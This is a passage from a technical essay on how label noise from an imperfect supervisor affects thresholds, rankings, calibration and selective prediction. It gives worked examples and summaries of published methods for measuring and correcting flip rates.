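The lower bound assumes that the student knows η̃ for each kind of case. It can fail if the student is only calibrated against the supervisor's marks, because the student may then give the same rating to cases with η̃ above one half and cases with η̃ below it. Suppose the student rates a group of solutions 0.95. For 96% of them, η̃ is 0.98 and there is no noise. The other 4% are all unacceptable and have a flip rate of 0.23, so their η̃ is also 0.23. The average η̃ is 0.95, so the student is calibrated against the marks, but only 94.1% of the group is acceptable.

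The damage is limited because, under symmetric noise, the chance that a case is truly 0 is never more than twice the chance that the supervisor marks it 0. If η̃ is at least one half, the first chance is no higher than the second. If η̃ is below one half, the supervisor marks the case 0 more than half the time, so twice that chance is more than 1, and no probability exceeds 1. Averaging this bound over the solutions with a calibrated rating of 0.95 shows that at least 90% of them are acceptable.

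### Unequal flip rates

With separate flip rates for the two labels, the same derivation gives a more general rule, also in the preprint by Menon and colleagues: η exceeds t exactly when η̃ exceeds ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)t. The noise leaves a threshold in place when this expression equals t, which happens at

t = ρ₀ / (ρ₀ + ρ₁).

This is the surviving threshold. It equals one half when the two flip rates are equal, so one half is special because of symmetry. For the lenient supervisor, with ρ₀ = 0.3 and ρ₁ = 0.1, it is 0.75. The noise moves posteriors towards that value, which is why a clean posterior of 0.8 fell to 0.78 and one of 0.4 rose to 0.54 in the earlier example.

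A supervisor who judges a case correctly with probability 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ and otherwise guesses, writing 1 with probability ρ₀/(ρ₀ + ρ₁), has exactly the flip rates ρ₀ and ρ₁. The guessing moves every posterior towards ρ₀/(ρ₀ + ρ₁), and only a posterior already equal to that value is unchanged. When the noise is symmetric, that value is 1/2.

The clean posterior is always on the same side of the surviving threshold as the noisy one, and at least as far from it. A rating above the threshold is therefore a safe lower bound on the clean posterior, while a rating below it is too high. When the lenient supervisor's student gives a rating of 0.70, the clean posterior is 0.67. For a supervisor who misses some bugs but never rejects a good solution, ρ₁ is 0 and the surviving threshold is 1, so every rating below 1 is too high. With ρ₀ = 0.3, the clean posterior for a rating of 0.95 is 0.93. Missing bugs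 is an obvious way for a weak supervisor to fail, and the claim that high confidence is safe needs some adjustment in that case.

Errors can also all go in the other direction. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, study surveys in which people give wrong yes-or-no answers. They cite misreporting rates of 23% and 50% for food stamp participation in two American surveys, and suggest that some recipients hide it out of shame. If half of all recipients deny it and nobody else claims to be one, the surviving threshold is 0 and every reported figure is too low. In a group where 40% report receiving food stamps, 80% would actually receive them.

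The surviving threshold depends only on the ratio of the two flip rates. If, for every kind of solution, the supervisor is three times as likely to pass a bad one as to reject a good one, then the 0.75 threshold survives however much the overall error rate varies. The overseer still has to learn the ratio from a source other than the marks.

If the ratio varies, each kind of case has its own surviving threshold, and in general no single threshold survives for all of them. Suppose the supervisor is lenient about Python programs, with the flip rates above, and equally strict about C programs, with the two rates exchanged. The surviving threshold is then 0.75 for Python and 0.25 for C. A Python program with a clean posterior of 0.4 gets a rating of 0.54, and a C program with a clean posterior of 0.6 gets 0.46, so both ratings are on the wrong side of one half. A threshold can still survive by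 luck if no clean posterior is close enough for the noise to move it across the threshold.

### Bounds without symmetry

If the flip rates are unknown and can take any values in each case that sum to less than 1, the interval for η is the whole range from 0 to 1. The rating of 0.78 could already belong to a certainly acceptable solution, and now it could also belong to a certainly unacceptable one, with ρ₀ = 0.78 and ρ₁ = 0.

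Mondal and Wang get a useful interval back by assuming that some group of cases shares the same flip rates while the clean posteriors within it differ. Every noisy posterior in the group lies between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₁, so the lowest one, L, is an upper limit on ρ₀, and the highest one, H, is a lower limit on 1 − ρ₁. This gives

(η̃ − L)/(1 − L) ≤ η ≤ η̃/H,

and they prove that no narrower interval follows from the same assumptions. The lenient supervisor's ratings run from 0.3 to 0.9 if the clean posteriors run from 0 to 1. For a rating of 0.78 the interval is then 0.69 to 0.87, which contains the true value of 0.80. For a rating of 0.54 it is 0.34 to 0.60, so without symmetry the labels may not even settle which answer is likelier.

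They also consider known caps on the flip rates, which might come from earlier studies or administrative records. For an overseer who wants only to avoid releasing bad solutions, only the cap on ρ₀ matters. If the supervisor never passes more than a share a of any kind of unacceptable solution, then η is at least (η̃ − a)/(1 − a), and a cutoff of t + a(1 − t) on η̃ guarantees that η is at least t. With a = 0.3 and t = 0.95, the cutoff is 0.965. This is only 0.015 above t, even though the supervisor may pass up to 30% of unacceptable solutions, because where nearly all solutions are acceptable, there are few bad ones to pass by mistake.

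The cap has to hold for the worst kind of solution, so if the supervisor passes 70% of solutions with a subtle bug, the cutoff has to be 0.985. The cutoff may also be too high for any solution to be released, as with the lenient supervisor, whose ratings never exceed 0.9.

In *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) give a general method for computing such bounds. They treat the probability of each combination of true and observed value as an unknown, write their assumptions as linear constraints on these unknowns, and compute the smallest and largest possible values of the quantity of interest. One constraint caps the total share of errors. If that cap is 5% for a single kind of solution, η is within 0.05 of η̃, so a rating of 0.95 guarantees only that η is at least 0.90. They argue that analysts should prefer bounds based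 on assumptions they can defend to exact answers based on assumptions chosen for convenience.

### When the class shares are known

A theorem by Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, seems to contradict the claim that noisy labels determine the likelier answer. They assume class-conditional noise with unknown flip rates and take the true share of each class as fixed. They prove that, under these assumptions, the noisy labels determine the likelier label of every case if and only if there are exactly two classes and both are equally common.

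For two classes the reason is easy to see. Let π be the share of solutions that are acceptable and π̃ the share that the supervisor marks as acceptable. Averaging the noise equation over all solutions gives π̃ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)π, and subtracting this from the equation for a single solution gives

η̃(x) − π̃ = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(η(x) − π).

So η is above π exactly when η̃ is above π̃, whatever the flip rates are, and the noisy labels therefore determine the threshold π. For any other threshold t, the cutoff on η̃ is π̃ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(t − π), which depends on the unknown flip rates. Predicting the more likely label requires t = 1/2, so the noisy labels determine the cutoff for that decision only if π is 1/2.

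Suppose the overseer knows that 60% of solutions are acceptable (π = 0.6) and sees that the lenient supervisor passes 66%. The true flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit these figures, but so do 0.18 and 0.02. A solution rated 0.59 has a clean posterior of 0.48 under the true rates and 0.51 under the alternative ones, so the overseer can't tell whether it is more likely to be acceptable or bad. The gap between the two posteriors grows as they move away from π. A solution rated 0.90 is certainly acceptable under the true rates but has a 10% chance of being bad under the alternative ones.

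For the balanced case, Bakshi and Maity propose weighting each mistake on an observed 1 by the share of observed 0s, and each mistake on an observed 0 by the share of observed 1s, which moves the cutoff from one half to π̃. In a simulation with logistic regression and two equally common classes, a model trained this way matched one trained on true labels once there were 2,500 examples. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap remained even with large samples. They point out that one can't tell from noisy labels alone whether the classes are balanced, so the balanced case is of limited practical use.

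By the same theorem, noisy labels never determine which label is more likely when there are three or more classes. When the classes are equally common, the proof pairs one set of flip rates with another that amounts to renaming three of the classes. Under at least one of the two sets, the supervisor gives some class a wrong label more often than the right one. The proof therefore doesn't cover a supervisor whom the overseer knows to be usually right about every class.

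This is consistent with the earlier result for symmetric noise because the assumptions differ. Menon and colleagues let the flip rate vary from case to case but require it to be the same for both labels. Bakshi and Maity assume that all cases with the same true label have the same flip rate, which may differ between the two labels by an unknown amount.

Assumptions about the clean posterior can also supply information that the noisy labels lack. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, show that only one combination of clean posterior and class-conditional noise rates fits the noisy labels if most observed labels are correct and the two true classes are "mutually irreducible". Classes are mutually irreducible when the clean posterior comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some cases and to 0 for others. This condition selects the combination that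 attributes as much of the uncertainty as possible to the supervisor. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* gets a unique answer by assuming that the clean posterior is a logistic function of known features, none of which is redundant.

An overseer can't confirm either assumption from the marks, and a wrong one can be dangerous. Suppose the flip rates in the last example are really 0.18 and 0.02, so even the best solutions have only a 90% chance of being acceptable. An overseer who assumes the best solutions are certain to be acceptable will infer flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and release those solutions as if they carried no risk.

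## The case that a correct ordering is enough

Suppose the overseer has 10,000 solutions and room in a code library for 1,000. The overseer wants the 1,000 most likely to be acceptable, and a student that ranks the solutions correctly can find them even if all its ratings are too high or too low. The overseer doesn't need to know whether any solution has a 0.95 chance of being acceptable.

The three worlds in the previous section fit the same marks but differ on the 0.95 threshold. In all three, though, a solution with a higher rating has at least as high a clean posterior, so the 1,000 highest-rated solutions are the best ones to take. This only works if the noise keeps the cases in the same order.

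### Boundary-consistent noise

Menon and colleagues describe boundary-consistent noise, which preserves the ordering of cases by η. Each case has a score, a case with a higher η always has a higher score, and a case's flip rates depend only on its score. As the score rises, neither flip rate may fall until η reaches one half, and neither may rise after that. Where the two flip rates differ, ρ₁ − ρ₀ must also never increase with the score.

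When the flip rates are equal, the margin identity gives a noisy margin equal to the clean margin times 1 − 2f. Of two solutions above one half, the one with the higher η has the larger margin and a flip rate that is no higher, so its noisy margin is also larger. The same reasoning works below one half, and symmetric noise never moves a case across one half, so the order survives. For example, flip rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 turn clean posteriors of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 into ratings of 0.52, 0.62 and 0.86.

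The condition on ρ₁ − ρ₀ matters when the flip rates are unequal. Suppose a supervisor's only error is to pass 40% of the unacceptable solutions where η is at most one half. This violates the condition, and a solution with η = 0.45 gets a rating of 0.67, which puts it above one with η = 0.6, whose rating stays at 0.6. If the supervisor's only error is instead to reject 40% of the acceptable solutions in that range, the condition is met. The first solution's rating is then 0.27, and the order is preserved.

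### The area under the ROC curve

The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable solution gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, so random ratings score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by η gives the highest AUC possible with the same information. A student's ranking regret is that maximum minus the student's AUC.

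Menon and colleagues prove that, under boundary-consistent noise,

ranking regret on true labels ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / (π(1 − π))] × (ranking regret on noisy labels) / (1 − 2ρmax),

where π and π̃ are the shares of true and observed 1s, and ρmax is half the largest sum of the two flip rates. The proof resembles the one for error rates. Ranking regret depends on the pairs of cases that the student puts in the wrong order, each weighted by the gap between their posteriors. The noise leaves the correct order of each pair unchanged and shrinks each gap to no less than 1 − 2ρmax of its size.

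The first factor can be large when acceptable solutions are rare. With a constant flip rate of 0.2, the whole multiplier is 1.7 if half the solutions are acceptable, 3.6 if 10% are, and 28 if 1% are. In the 1% case, a student whose AUC on the marks is 0.01 below the maximum could be 0.28 below the maximum on the true labels. The bound is exact for class-conditional noise, so a tighter proof would not reduce these figures.

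Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, show what class-conditional noise does to the AUC of any ranking, good or bad:

noisy AUC − 1/2 = a × (true AUC − 1/2).

Here a is 1 minus the share of observed 1s that are really 0, minus the share of observed 0s that are really 1. If 60% of solutions are acceptable, the lenient supervisor's marks give a = 0.64, and a student with a true AUC of 0.95 appears to have 0.79. The overseer can't recover the 0.95 without knowing a, but can still pick the better of two students, because the better one also has the higher AUC on the supervisor's marks. This holds even if neither student is flexible enough to come near the best possible ranking.

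*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) checks this in a simulation. It compares 100 scoring functions of varying quality on clean labels and on labels with a noise level of 0.1. It multiplies the scores of half the functions by 10, which doesn't change their rankings but does change any loss that depends on the size of the scores. AUC kept the scoring functions in the right order.

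### When symmetric noise scrambles the order

Symmetric noise need not be boundary-consistent. In the earlier example with f = η/2, a case with a clean posterior of 0.7 ranked above one with 0.9. The same reversal occurs in a more natural setting, when some kinds of solution are harder to check than others.

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10% of Python programs and 40% of C programs. A Python program with η = 0.65 then gets a rating of 0.62, while a C program with η = 0.95 gets 0.59. If half of the solutions are these Python programs and half are these C programs, an overseer who takes the top-rated half gets the Python programs, 65% of which are acceptable, and passes over the C programs, 95% of which are acceptable.

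The order is still correct within each language, so the overseer could take a fixed number from each. To do this, the overseer would need to know that the flip rate depends on language, and the marks don't show that.

Symmetric noise can reorder cases on the same side of one half, but never cases on opposite sides. If the descriptions determine the true labels, every acceptable solution therefore still has a rating above one half and ranks above every unacceptable one, which has a rating below it. The best possible AUC is then 1, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on label bias in clinical data, points out that it is also 1 within every group of patients. The reordering does harm only where η itself lies strictly between 0 and 1.

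### The controlled discovery rate

Scott gives a formal version of the library problem. Under the controlled discovery rate criterion, a classifier may flag at most a share α of all cases, and the best classifier catches the largest share of the true 1s within that limit. This criterion suits cases where someone must follow up everything flagged, such as a search whose user will look only at the top results. A queue for human review is the same problem with the labels swapped.

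The best choice is to flag the cases with the highest η. If a flagged case had a lower η than an unflagged one, swapping them would catch more true 1s on average without flagging more cases. The best rule therefore flags the cases with η above a threshold t, chosen so that a share α of cases lies above it. If many cases are tied at t, the rule picks among them at random.

Suppose the noise is monotone, so that η̃ = φ(η) for some strictly increasing function φ. Then η exceeds t exactly when η̃ exceeds φ(t), so the student can flag the right cases by using φ(t) as its cutoff. The overseer can find this cutoff without knowing φ or using any labels, by choosing the value that leaves a share α of the ratings above it.

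For example, suppose the solutions form five equal groups:

| Clean posterior | Rating under the lenient supervisor |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 |

An overseer who can take 40% of the solutions correctly takes the top two groups. Going by the noisy labels, 82.5% of these solutions are acceptable and they include half of all acceptable solutions, but the true figures are 87.5% and 59%. The labels identify the best set but not how good it is. That is enough if the overseer is only short of space, but not if the library has a minimum standard, because the best tenth of a poor batch may still be mostly bad.

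Scott calls a criterion immune to a kind of noise if the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. The error rate is immune to symmetric noise, the balanced error to class-conditional noise, AUC to boundary-consistent noise, and the controlled discovery rate to all monotone noise.

Scott regards symmetry as a strong assumption in practice. If an acceptable solution looks clearly unacceptable, an annotator will probably reject it, so Scott expects ρ₁ to approach 1 as η approaches 0. In the extreme case, the annotator judges only by the description and writes 1 with probability φ(η), whatever the true label is. The two flip rates then sum to 1, which violates the assumption behind the inverted noise equation. But the student's ratings equal φ(η), so they still rank every case correctly if φ is strictly increasing.

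The result also allows the mix of cases to change between training and use. A student that learned mostly from short programs can rank a batch of mostly long ones, and the overseer finds the new cutoff by counting ratings in that batch. Every kind of case in the new batch must also occur in the training data, and a single increasing function must still link the student's ratings to the clean posteriors. The share of acceptable solutions may change too, provided that the mix of cases among acceptable solutions and the mix among unacceptable ones both stay the same.

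With finite data, some cases end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. Scott's bound on their share depends on the student's largest error in estimating η̃ and on the number of unlabelled cases available for placing the cutoff. Heavy noise makes errors in estimating η̃ matter more. At a constant flip rate of 0.4, all ratings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so an error of 0.01 in a rating corresponds to an error of 0.05 in the clean posterior.

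### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a model as a classifier paired with a selection function that decides which cases to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. An overseer can fix the coverage and minimize the risk, or cap the risk and maximize the coverage.

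Fixing the coverage at 60% means accepting the 60% of answers in which the student is most confident, and finding the cutoff requires no labels. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) set this cutoff from the features of the cases alone. They need labels only for a second stage, which controls the risk on the accepted cases.

Limiting the risk requires labels from the start. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes one procedure that uses labelled calibration cases to compute a high-probability upper bound on the selective risk at each possible confidence cutoff. The procedure then picks a cutoff whose bound doesn't exceed the target. If the calibration labels come from the supervisor, however, the guarantee covers only how often the student disagrees with the supervisor.

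With a constant symmetric flip rate f, the earlier relation between noisy and true error rates also holds among the answered cases:

noisy selective risk = f + (1 − 2f) × true selective risk.

If f = 0.1, a true risk of 2% appears as 11.6%. Even a student that makes no errors appears to have a risk of 10%, so it can't meet a 5% target at any coverage, and the procedure can't certify any cutoff.

An overseer who knows that f is 0.1 can raise the target on noisy labels to 14%, which corresponds to a true risk of 5%. But overestimating f is dangerous, because if f is really 0.05, a noisy risk of 14% means a true risk of 10%.

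The relevant flip rate is the one among the answered cases, which may differ from the overall rate. Under boundary-consistent noise, the most confident answers tend to be on the cases with the fewest labelling errors. If the flip rate is 0.2 overall but 0.05 among the answered cases, an overseer who uses 0.2 will set the noisy target at 23% and could accept a true risk of 20%.

Symmetric noise makes the uncorrected risk estimate conservative. As long as the student gives the likelier answer, its noisy risk is at least as high as its true risk, so a student that meets the target on noisy labels also meets it on true ones. This doesn't hold for unequal flip rates. With the supervisor who misses some bugs but never rejects a good solution, every rating below 1 is too high, so the student's "acceptable" answers look safer than they are.

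### The order of confidence

Monotone noise preserves the ranking of cases by η, but a selective classifier with fixed coverage needs to rank them by confidence. The student's confidence is the posterior when it answers 1 and 1 minus the posterior when it answers 0. The classifier therefore compares cases on opposite sides of one half by their distance from it.

| Clean posterior | Flip rate | Noisy posterior | True confidence | Noisy confidence |
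|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The noise keeps the two posteriors in order, since 0.66 is above 0.23, but it reverses the order of confidence. If the two kinds of case are equally common and the student may answer only half of all cases, it answers those with η = 0.2 and is wrong 20% of the time. Answering the others would have made it wrong only 10% of the time.

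This can happen even when the noise is symmetric and boundary-consistent. The flip rate could rise from 0.05 at η = 0.2 to 0.35 at η = 0.5, then fall only to 0.3 at η = 0.9. The supervisor makes the most mistakes on the hardest cases, as the assumption requires, but recognises bad solutions much more easily than good ones.

Class-conditional noise can have the same effect. Under the lenient supervisor, a solution with η = 0.2 gets a rating of 0.42, so a true confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.58. A solution with η = 0.75 still gets a rating of 0.75, so it now looks safer to answer.

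Label noise preserves the order of confidence if the flip rate f is the same for both labels, depends only on the distance d between η and one half, and never increases with d. The size of the noisy margin is then (1 − 2f)d, and neither factor falls as d grows. This extra symmetry requires a case with η = 0.2 to have the same flip rate as one with η = 0.8.

The closest published condition is probably Bylander noise, which Menon and colleagues take from Tom Bylander's work in the 1990s. Under Bylander noise, the flip rate is the same at equal distances on either side of the boundary, but distance is measured in the score. Confidence keeps its order if η is also symmetric in the score, so that equal distances on either side mean equal confidence.

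An overseer who doubts this symmetry can avoid comparing the two sides by fixing the share of cases answered on each side. For example, the student could answer 1 for the top 30% of cases and 0 for the bottom 20%. Under monotone noise, these are the best cases to choose for those shares. The noisy labels don't determine whether 30 and 20 is a better split than 20 and 30.

### Selective prediction on clinical data

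*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests selective prediction with noisy medical labels. It takes five clinical datasets, treats the recorded labels as true, and flips 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels and none of the negative ones. This noise is class-conditional, so it preserves the order of η but not necessarily the one-half threshold or the order of confidence.

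The noise did harm the threshold. On a dataset for predicting mortality, with 40% of positives flipped, a logistic regression fitted without correcting for the noise misclassified 33.2% of its training cases, measured against their true labels. With a correction for the known flip rates, the figure was 19.4%.

The correction didn't help identify which predictions were wrong. For each model, the noisy labels made 19.5% of predictions look wrong when they were right or right when they were wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues call this "regret", in a different sense from the one used so far, and prove that its expected rate equals the probability that a label is wrong, given the case and its observed label.

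They therefore propose another way to rank cases, which they call ambiguity. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the flip rates and the class shares to draw a plausible set of labelling errors.
2. Undo these errors to get a plausible clean dataset, and train a model on it.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each case, count how often the model's prediction disagrees with the plausible clean label.

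The selective classifier then abstains on the cases with the most disagreement. On a dataset of 15,254 cases, with 20% of positives flipped, abstaining on 40% of cases this way gave a selective error 6.6% lower than abstaining by the model's predicted probability.

The confidence problem may explain part of this gain. When 20% of positives are flipped, η̃ = 0.8η, so a certain positive gets a noisy confidence of only 0.8, while a case with η = 0.2 gets a confidence of 0.84 in the negative label. But the ambiguity score has another advantage in this comparison, because it can use each test case's noisy label as well as its features.

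The method needs a correct noise model, including the flip rates and, for class-conditional noise, the true class shares. Nagaraj and colleagues knew the flip rates because they added the noise themselves. They suggest assuming a higher noise rate when in doubt. Their result is therefore better evidence for measuring the noise than for relying on the ranking from noisy labels.

A second test used real noise, from 992 experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. A label of 1 means an experiment gave a statistically significant result, and some of these results are false positives. This time the selective classifier abstained where models trained on plausible clean datasets disagreed with the main model. Skipping 20% of experiments this way improved the share of successful ones by 10.7% compared with using predicted probabilities.

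The flip rates in this test are questionable because Nagaraj and colleagues use each experiment's p-value as the probability that it would give a false positive. The significance cutoff sets that probability, while the p-value measures how extreme one particular result was.

### What survives under each kind of noise

The table below assumes that nobody knows the flip rates and that the student has learned η̃ exactly. "No" means the property can fail. The overseer cannot locate a threshold such as 0.95 under any of these kinds of noise without further information.

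| Kind of noise | Decision at one half | Order of η: best share α, highest AUC | Order of confidence: best answers at fixed coverage | Noisy selective risk is at least the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate for all cases and both labels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetric | yes | no | no | yes |
| Symmetric and boundary-consistent | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetric, with a flip rate that depends only on the distance of η from one half and never increases with it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
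| Class-conditional | no | yes | no | no |
| Monotone | no | yes | no | no |

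## The case for measuring the noise and correcting for it

The overseer can't tell from the supervisor's marks alone which solutions have at least a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, because that depends on flip rates the marks don't reveal. But the overseer can learn the flip rates in other ways, for example by having several supervisors mark the same solutions or by paying an expert to check a few hundred of them. If that works, cost is the only obstacle to identifying the solutions that meet the 0.95 threshold.

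### Known flip rates

Suppose first that the overseer already knows the flip rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the inverted noise equation to each mark A, which is 0 or 1, to get a corrected label:

(A − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For the lenient supervisor, with ρ₀ = 0.3 and ρ₁ = 0.1, the correction turns a mark of 1 into 1.17 and a mark of 0 into −0.5. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected marks have the correct average. Among solutions with a clean posterior of 0.95, the supervisor marks 87% as acceptable, so the corrected marks average 0.87 × 1.17 − 0.13 × 0.5, which is 0.95.

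Correcting the labels works at every threshold, but it makes the averages less precise. The corrected labels for these solutions have a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for true labels, so the overseer needs six or seven times as many corrected labels to get the same precision.

The same correction works during training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) correct a neural network's training loss in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. If one knows how often each class turns into each other class, the correction takes at most a matrix inversion and a multiplication. The usual cross-entropy loss has its lowest expected value when the output equals the true probability, so a flexible student trained with the corrected loss approaches η instead of η̃.

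Patrini and colleagues assume class-conditional noise. Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, make the corresponding correction for symmetric noise. It needs a single flip rate f(x) for each case instead of a matrix. Minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels is then equivalent to minimising the original loss on true labels. They require the loss to be classification-calibrated, which guarantees only that minimising it identifies the more likely label. Cross-entropy meets this condition and also recovers η, so the method works at every threshold if the flip rates are correct.

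If the overseer uses a wrong rate g(x), the student learns

1/2 + [(1 − 2f(x)) / (1 − 2g(x))] × (η(x) − 1/2),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. This is on the correct side of one half for any g below one half, so errors in the flip rate do no harm there. They do at other thresholds. If the true rate is 0.2, a clean posterior of 0.90 becomes 0.98 when g is 0.25 and 0.84 when g is 0.15. Aydın and colleagues offer several ways to estimate the rates, but since one noisy label per case can't determine f(x), any such estimate needs a further assumption or further data.

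Calibration needs less information than training because it requires only the average accuracy at each level of confidence. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) groups cases by confidence and corrects each group's accuracy. With two classes and a constant flip rate f, the correction follows from the earlier relation between noisy and true error rates. For example, if f = 0.2, a noisy accuracy of 0.77 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.95. Penso then fits a temperature, a single number that scales all of a network's confidences up or down, to the corrected accuracies. Fitting the temperature to uncorrected noisy labels can leave the network worse calibrated than before.

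### Estimating the rates without further labels

The overseer may not need more labels if some solutions are almost certainly acceptable and others almost certainly bad. Among certainly acceptable solutions, the share marked 0 is ρ₁. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding such groups under class-conditional noise. For each class, the method selects a group that contains at least a chosen share of all cases and in which as many marks as possible name that class. The marks within the group then give the flip rates. A common earlier method used only the case with the highest estimated noisy posterior, so one bad estimate could ruin the result. Using a group avoids this, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size.

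The remaining error depends on what share of the best solutions are acceptable. As before, assuming they all are is dangerous if some aren't. If only 95% are and the estimate of ρ₀ is correct, every corrected posterior is the true one divided by 0.95, so a solution that seems to have a 0.95 chance of being acceptable really has a 0.90 chance. The overseer can use the estimated rates to compute a cutoff for any threshold, but in this example the error is largest near 1, where the overseer needs precision.

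*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a classifier without clean labels or a known noise rate. The method gives less weight to cases whose noisy label contradicts the classifier's prediction, then fits a non-decreasing curve from ratings to probabilities. The tests used random forests on nine small datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The method reduced this error from 15.8 to 5.3 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong, and from 21.2 to 12.7 points when 30% were wrong. At 40% it increased the error slightly, and Liu and colleagues advise collecting cleaner labels or modelling the noise when labels are that inconsistent. Averaged over all noise rates, the error was 11.3 points, compared with 5.7 for a calibrator trained on clean labels.

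The method treats contradictions as probable labelling errors, which is reasonable when the true labels are nearly certain. But if the labels were already correct and 80% of a group were acceptable, giving less weight to the other 20% would push the estimate above 80%.

### Several labels for each case

If several supervisors mark the same solutions, their agreement provides new information. Take a group of solutions in which each supervisor has fixed flip rates. The unknowns are the share of acceptable solutions and two flip rates per supervisor. The marks provide the frequency of each possible pattern:

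| Supervisors per solution | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

With one supervisor, a high share of 1s could mean good solutions or a lenient supervisor. Two supervisors are still not enough in general to determine the flip rates. If half of the solutions are acceptable and two supervisors agree on 62% of them, their symmetric flip rates could be 0.1 and 0.35, or 0.2 and 0.3. Each possible pair of marks has the same frequency in both cases.

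Three supervisors are enough to measure the noise if their errors are independent given the true label. Each supervisor's marks must also carry some information, the group must contain both acceptable and bad solutions, and the overseer must know of a particular supervisor who passes acceptable solutions more often than bad ones. Without this last condition, the data would fit equally well with the two true labels swapped.

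Hanada and Futami give a proof based on correlations. When errors are independent, the marks of two supervisors are correlated only because both depend on the true label. Let π be the share of acceptable solutions and let dⱼ be 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ for supervisor j. The covariance of the marks of supervisors j and k is

Cⱼₖ = π(1 − π)dⱼdₖ.

Now subtract each supervisor's average mark from that supervisor's marks, multiply the three results for each solution, and average the products. This gives

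T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

Squaring T and dividing by the three covariances removes the flip rates:

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = 1/(π(1 − π)) − 4.

Suppose all three supervisors are as lenient as before and 80% of the solutions are acceptable. Each covariance is 0.0576 and T is −0.0207, so the ratio is 2.25 and π must be 0.8 or 0.2. Because T is negative, π is 0.8, and the covariances then give d = 0.6. Each supervisor passes 78% of solutions, so ρ₀ = 0.78 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.3, which gives ρ₁ = 0.1.

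The overseer can repeat this for each kind of solution, which allows the flip rates to differ between kinds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant*, state that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates of an individual case. But three marks on one solution show only one of eight possible patterns. To estimate how common each pattern is, the overseer needs many solutions with similar flip rates and similar clean posteriors.

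Symmetric noise takes fewer labels to measure. If two supervisors with independent errors have the same flip rate f on one kind of solution, they disagree on a fraction 2f(1 − f) of those solutions. A disagreement rate of 32% means f is 0.2, and the overseer can then apply the cutoff of 0.77 that corresponds to a threshold of 0.95.

### Two supervisors and a model's ratings

Hanada and Futami also prove that two supervisors are enough if a model's ratings can split the cases into a low group and a high group. Each group provides three frequencies, which makes six in total. There are also six unknowns, namely the four flip rates and the share of acceptable solutions in each group. The frequencies determine all six if these conditions hold:

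- The supervisors' errors are independent given the true label and the rating.
- Each supervisor passes acceptable solutions more often than bad ones.
- Both groups contain acceptable and bad solutions, in different proportions.
- Each supervisor's flip rates are the same in both groups.

The ratings don't have to be calibrated, but the last condition is strong. For a given true label, a supervisor's chance of error must not depend on the model's rating. This excludes supervisors who make fewer mistakes on the solutions the model rates highest. Hanada and Futami need the condition for their corrected labels as well as for this theorem.

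Suppose the flip rate averages 0.2 but is only 0.05 for the highest-rated solutions, of which 85% are acceptable. The supervisor marks 81.5% of these as acceptable. An overseer who corrects with the average rate gets (0.815 − 0.2)/0.6, which is slightly above 1, so the overseer treats them all as certainly acceptable and releases them, although 15% are bad.

### Recalibration with corrected labels

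Hanada and Futami tested their corrections on four tabular datasets, including data on incomes and credit defaults. They trained six kinds of model on the original labels, then had two to four simulated annotators with various flip rates label fresh cases. They estimated the flip rates from these annotations and the models' ratings, with a typical error of between 0.01 and 0.02. The simplest recalibration method divides the ratings into ten ranges and replaces each rating with the average label in its range. These are the averages over all four datasets:

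| Recalibration | Calibration error (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.03 | 81.75% |
| To the average annotation | 10.05 | 82.47% |
| To corrected labels | 1.37 | 82.48% |

The two recalibrated versions are equally accurate, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of seven. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the decision at one half. Not every form of recalibration worked. On MEPS, a medical spending dataset, fitting a temperature to corrected labels increased the calibration error from 10.65 to 12.09 points.

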